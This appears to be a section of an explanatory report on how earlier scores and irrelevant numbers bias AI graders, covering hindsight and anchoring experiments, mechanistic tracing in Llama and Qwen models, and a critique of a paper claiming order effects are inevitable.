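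Jhang adapted this for language models, using 90 short situations with two possible outcomes each. In one call, the model estimated the probability of an outcome. In another, the prompt stated that the outcome had happened, then told the model to ignore this and judge from the situation alone. The second estimate was slightly lower on average for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two reasoning settings, whereas human hindsight bias would have raised it. After allowing for margins of error, the minimum drop ranged from 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model.

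The models may have overcorrected. When Jhang removed the instruction to ignore the outcome, Sonnet's estimates were 3.9 points higher. But the retrospective question was also worded differently, the situations were public, and the first estimates contained some random variation, so Jhang does not single out a cause.

Fischhoff had to compare groups of people, because nobody can both know and not know the same outcome. Jhang could compare each model's answers with and without the outcome. A school makes the same kind of comparison when it runs an AI grader with and without earlier scores or labels.

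### Being told to forget

In experiments on directed forgetting, people study a list of words, are told to forget it, and then study a second list. They usually recall fewer words from the first list than people who were not told to forget it. Psychologists have proposed that they stop rehearsing the words, or that the instruction makes the words harder to retrieve. Jurors face a related task when a judge tells them to disregard evidence, and studies of mock juries have found that the evidence often still affects verdicts.

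Neither explanation of directed forgetting fits a model reading a prompt, because the model has not memorised the score and has no need to rehearse it. The score stays in the prompt until someone deletes it, even if the prompt also includes the instruction "Ignore the previous score". The instruction can change how the model uses the score, which may be why warnings helped GPT-4.1 with some of the messaging company's data.

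An examiner who waits six months before re-marking a script may have forgotten the first mark. Waiting makes no difference to an AI grader that keeps no memory, because it sees the first mark only if the prompt includes it. The same prompt gives it the same exposure six months later, and it can grade the script blind a second later if the mark is left out.

### What carries over between calls

Some products do keep information about earlier grades. The table compares where it persists and what a blind grade requires.

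| Set-up | Where an earlier score persists | How to get a blind grade |
|---|---|---|
| Plain API call | Only in the new request, if someone includes it | Leave it out |
| Cached prompt | In saved calculations, usable only if the request contains the same text | Leave it out |
| Assistant with stored memories | In notes that software adds to later prompts | Turn off the memory feature |
| Agent that keeps notes | In files it can open | Give it a folder without them |
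| Model trained on its own grades | In its weights | Use a version from before that training |

When a provider caches a prompt, it stores the intermediate numbers that the model calculated for each token. Without the cache, the model would calculate the same numbers again, so clearing it makes the next request slower or more expensive but should not change the grade, apart from ordinary variation between runs. Deleting a stored memory is different because it changes the text that the model receives. If a prompt contains the first marker's score, the grader is exposed to that score whether or not the prompt is cached.

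Stored notes are more like a diary than human memory, since the model reads them afresh each time. They can still produce something close to the misinformation effect. Suppose an agent saves space by replacing its full record of an essay with a short summary, in which it wrongly writes that the essay has no conclusion. If later calls receive only the summary, the model no longer has the original evidence it would need to correct the error.

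Training on earlier grades is the strongest exception to the idea that a model keeps no memory. It can change later grades even when the prompt contains no scores and there is no saved note to delete. Further training can weaken the effect, which is the closest parallel here to gradual forgetting.

### Tracing anchoring inside a model

Huang and colleagues used a method called activation patching to study what happens inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between prompt and answer, which experiments on prompts and grades cannot show. The method compares three runs. The clean run uses the normal prompt, and the corrupted run disturbs it. The restoration run repeats the corrupted run but puts back the clean run's internal state for one token in one of the model's 32 layers, which are successive stages of calculation. If this brings the answer back, the restored state carried information that mattered.

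The researchers used ten questions that had already shown an anchoring effect. In six of them, the model first said whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number, then gave its own estimate. The number and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers, and they mattered no more than the ordinary words naming the subject of the question. The researchers conclude that anchoring is shallow.

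The model's own answer of "Higher" or "Lower" had hardly any effect on its estimate. In the selective accessibility account, making that comparison brings one-sided facts to mind, so this result gives the account little support in this model. The result does not rule out the account, because the model could have used the comparison without relying on that one token.

As a model processes text, information moves from one token's position to later ones. "Shallow" could therefore also mean that the information leaves the anchor's position in the early layers and affects the answer later.

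Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, traced the connections between a model's components. They gave four models 100 factual questions with nine possible answers each. A sentence before each question described a slot machine stopping on a low or high number. In the control prompt, a string of Xs of the same length replaced the number, so prompt length could not explain a difference in the answers. The table shows how far the average answer moved, as a percentage of the range of options.

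| Model | After a low number | After a high number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −11.2 | +13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.5 | +4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −6.3 | +2.3 |

To measure competition between the correct answer and the slot-machine number, they used

$$m = \text{logit}(\text{correct}) - \text{logit}(\text{anchor})$$

A logit is the raw score a model gives an option before converting scores into probabilities. The researchers ranked the connections by their estimated effect on $m$. They kept the top-ranked connections at their control-run values, replaced everything else with values from the run with the number, and measured how much of the control value of $m$ this restored.

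The most important connections were mainly in the earlier layers in Llama but in the middle and later layers in Qwen, so the shallow pattern does not hold in every model. Within a model, much the same connections mattered for low and high numbers. Of the top 5% of connections for one, 66% to 71% were also in the top 5% for the other. Training a model to follow instructions changed which connections mattered. When tested in Qwen2.5-7B on low numbers, that model's own top 5% recovered 92% of the difference in $m$, but the top 5% from its instruction-trained version recovered only 29%.

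This is good evidence that an irrelevant number affects these models' answers through identifiable routes. It doesn't show that the models start from the number and adjust, or that the number makes facts consistent with it more prominent. The models are small and chose among fixed answers to factual questions. Nobody has shown that an earlier score affects a model's essay grading through the same routes.

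### A jump in one test, a gradual shift in another

Two experiments on graders measured token probabilities and seem to support different conclusions. On one piece of creative writing, the record of a failing score changed the first digit of GPT-4.1's grade from a probable 5 to a near-certain 4. In the batch study, Temkit found that the probabilities themselves had moved across most of the 21 code items, for both GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, so the verdicts had not changed only because a tiny change had pushed them over the line between "yes" and "no".

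The results differ partly because the scales differ. Kapetanovic and colleagues measured the first digit of the score, which can make a drop of a tenth of a point look like a complete reversal. This can't happen with "yes" and "no" answers, which have no decimals. The first result also comes from a single text, while the second comes from a set of items.

"Gradual" here means probabilities took intermediate values. It doesn't mean that the models slowly adjusted, as people do in the first account of anchoring, or that the effect built up steadily with each verdict.

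### Are order effects unavoidable?

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, claim to prove that three effects are inevitable in models that write one token at a time: anchoring, sensitivity to order, and primacy, the extra influence of what comes first. Such models can draw only on earlier tokens, so the first token can affect every later step. Wu and colleagues measure this advantage as the total attention that token $j$ receives:

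$$\Phi(j) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=j}^{n} \mathbb{E}\left[A_{ij}^{(\ell)}\right]$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $n$ is the number of tokens, and $A_{ij}^{(\ell)}$ is the share of attention that token $i$ gives token $j$ in layer $\ell$. They claim that an earlier token always has a higher total than a later one.

The proof counts the attention that the earlier token receives before the later one appears, but leaves out the term for any difference in the attention the two receive afterwards. That difference is zero only in special cases, such as when every token divides its attention equally.

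A three-token text and a single layer are enough to show the problem. The first token can attend only to itself. Suppose the second gives 0.10 of its attention to the first and 0.90 to itself, and the third gives 0.05 to the first, 0.90 to the second and 0.05 to itself. The first token then receives a total of 1.15 and the second receives 1.80, so the later of the two has the advantage.

Another weakness of the theorem on primacy is that it shows only that some change of order changes some output. Any useful model has that property, because "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" mean different things. The proof also assumes that position affects the output. Even a model that always favoured the last item would satisfy the paper's definition of primacy.

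The anchoring theorem, if correct, would show that the answer contains some information about the number, but not that the answer moves towards it. Wu and colleagues estimate this information at 3.2 nats (a unit of information) or more for a typical model. But learning which of two equally likely numbers appeared provides at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, so the estimate cannot hold for an ordinary comparison of a high and a low anchor.

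Their third theorem concerns the computation needed to remove order effects by averaging over every possible order, which grows very quickly with the number of items. A grader comparing two answers has only two orders to average over. Averaging also doesn't remove the influence of an earlier score, because the score stays in the prompt in every order.

The tests used twelve models from the generation of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. An irrelevant number appeared in one of eight sentences, and an exponential curve fit the decline in its influence better than the alternatives did. The curve can describe an average tendency in these models, but it can't show that every future model will share it. The median effect on gpt-oss-120B's answers to familiar questions was zero, so a visible change in answers isn't inevitable, although the model's probabilities may still have changed.

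Wu and colleagues also predicted an effect of 0.35 to 0.55 standard deviations in people. The part of their formula that comes from the language models equals only about 0.05. They get the larger figures by multiplying this by a scaling constant of about 7 to 11, which they took from earlier research on people.

In their experiment with 289 people, a number influenced judgements more when it came before the background information than after it. They report an effect of 0.52, which is within the predicted range, but their published means and standard deviations imply about 0.79 and their test statistic implies about 0.76, both outside that range. The result still suggests that order affects people's judgements. This is a reason to test AI graders with different orders, but it doesn't prove that every order effect is impossible to correct.

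### Do the human terms help?

The case for using the human terms is that they have led researchers to real effects. The idea of threshold priming came from human assessors, and researchers later found the effect in models. Research on people also suggests that uncertain judgements are the easiest to move, and Temkit found the same pattern in graders. Owusu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models followed irrelevant numbers when uncertain but resisted them when confident, even when wrong. Someone designing a check can use such predictions without knowing the mechanism. Valencia-Clavijo, for example, reports anchoring in models without claiming that they share the human process.

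The argument against using human memory terms for models is that people who borrow the term tend to borrow the human explanation too. Huang and colleagues relate anchoring to the theory that people make a fast, automatic judgement and then correct it with effort. They therefore designed a prompt that told the model to set its own standard before answering. The prompt reduced the share of anchored questions from 34.7% to 24.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but not for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the share was 40.0% without it and 40.8% with it. The human account of hindsight would also have predicted the wrong direction in Jhang's experiment.

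Resemblance is especially weak evidence when the test is famous. A model may have been trained on many descriptions of the United Nations experiment and could reproduce the published pattern for that reason, so Valencia-Clavijo left the United Nations question out of his rankings.

"Anchoring" is a reasonable name for a measured shift towards a number, but it doesn't explain the shift. "Remembering" and "forgetting" are riskier terms for a model call that keeps no memory, because they suggest the wrong fix. A school that thinks its grader remembers the first mark might start a new session or wait a week. Neither will help if the software includes that mark in every request.
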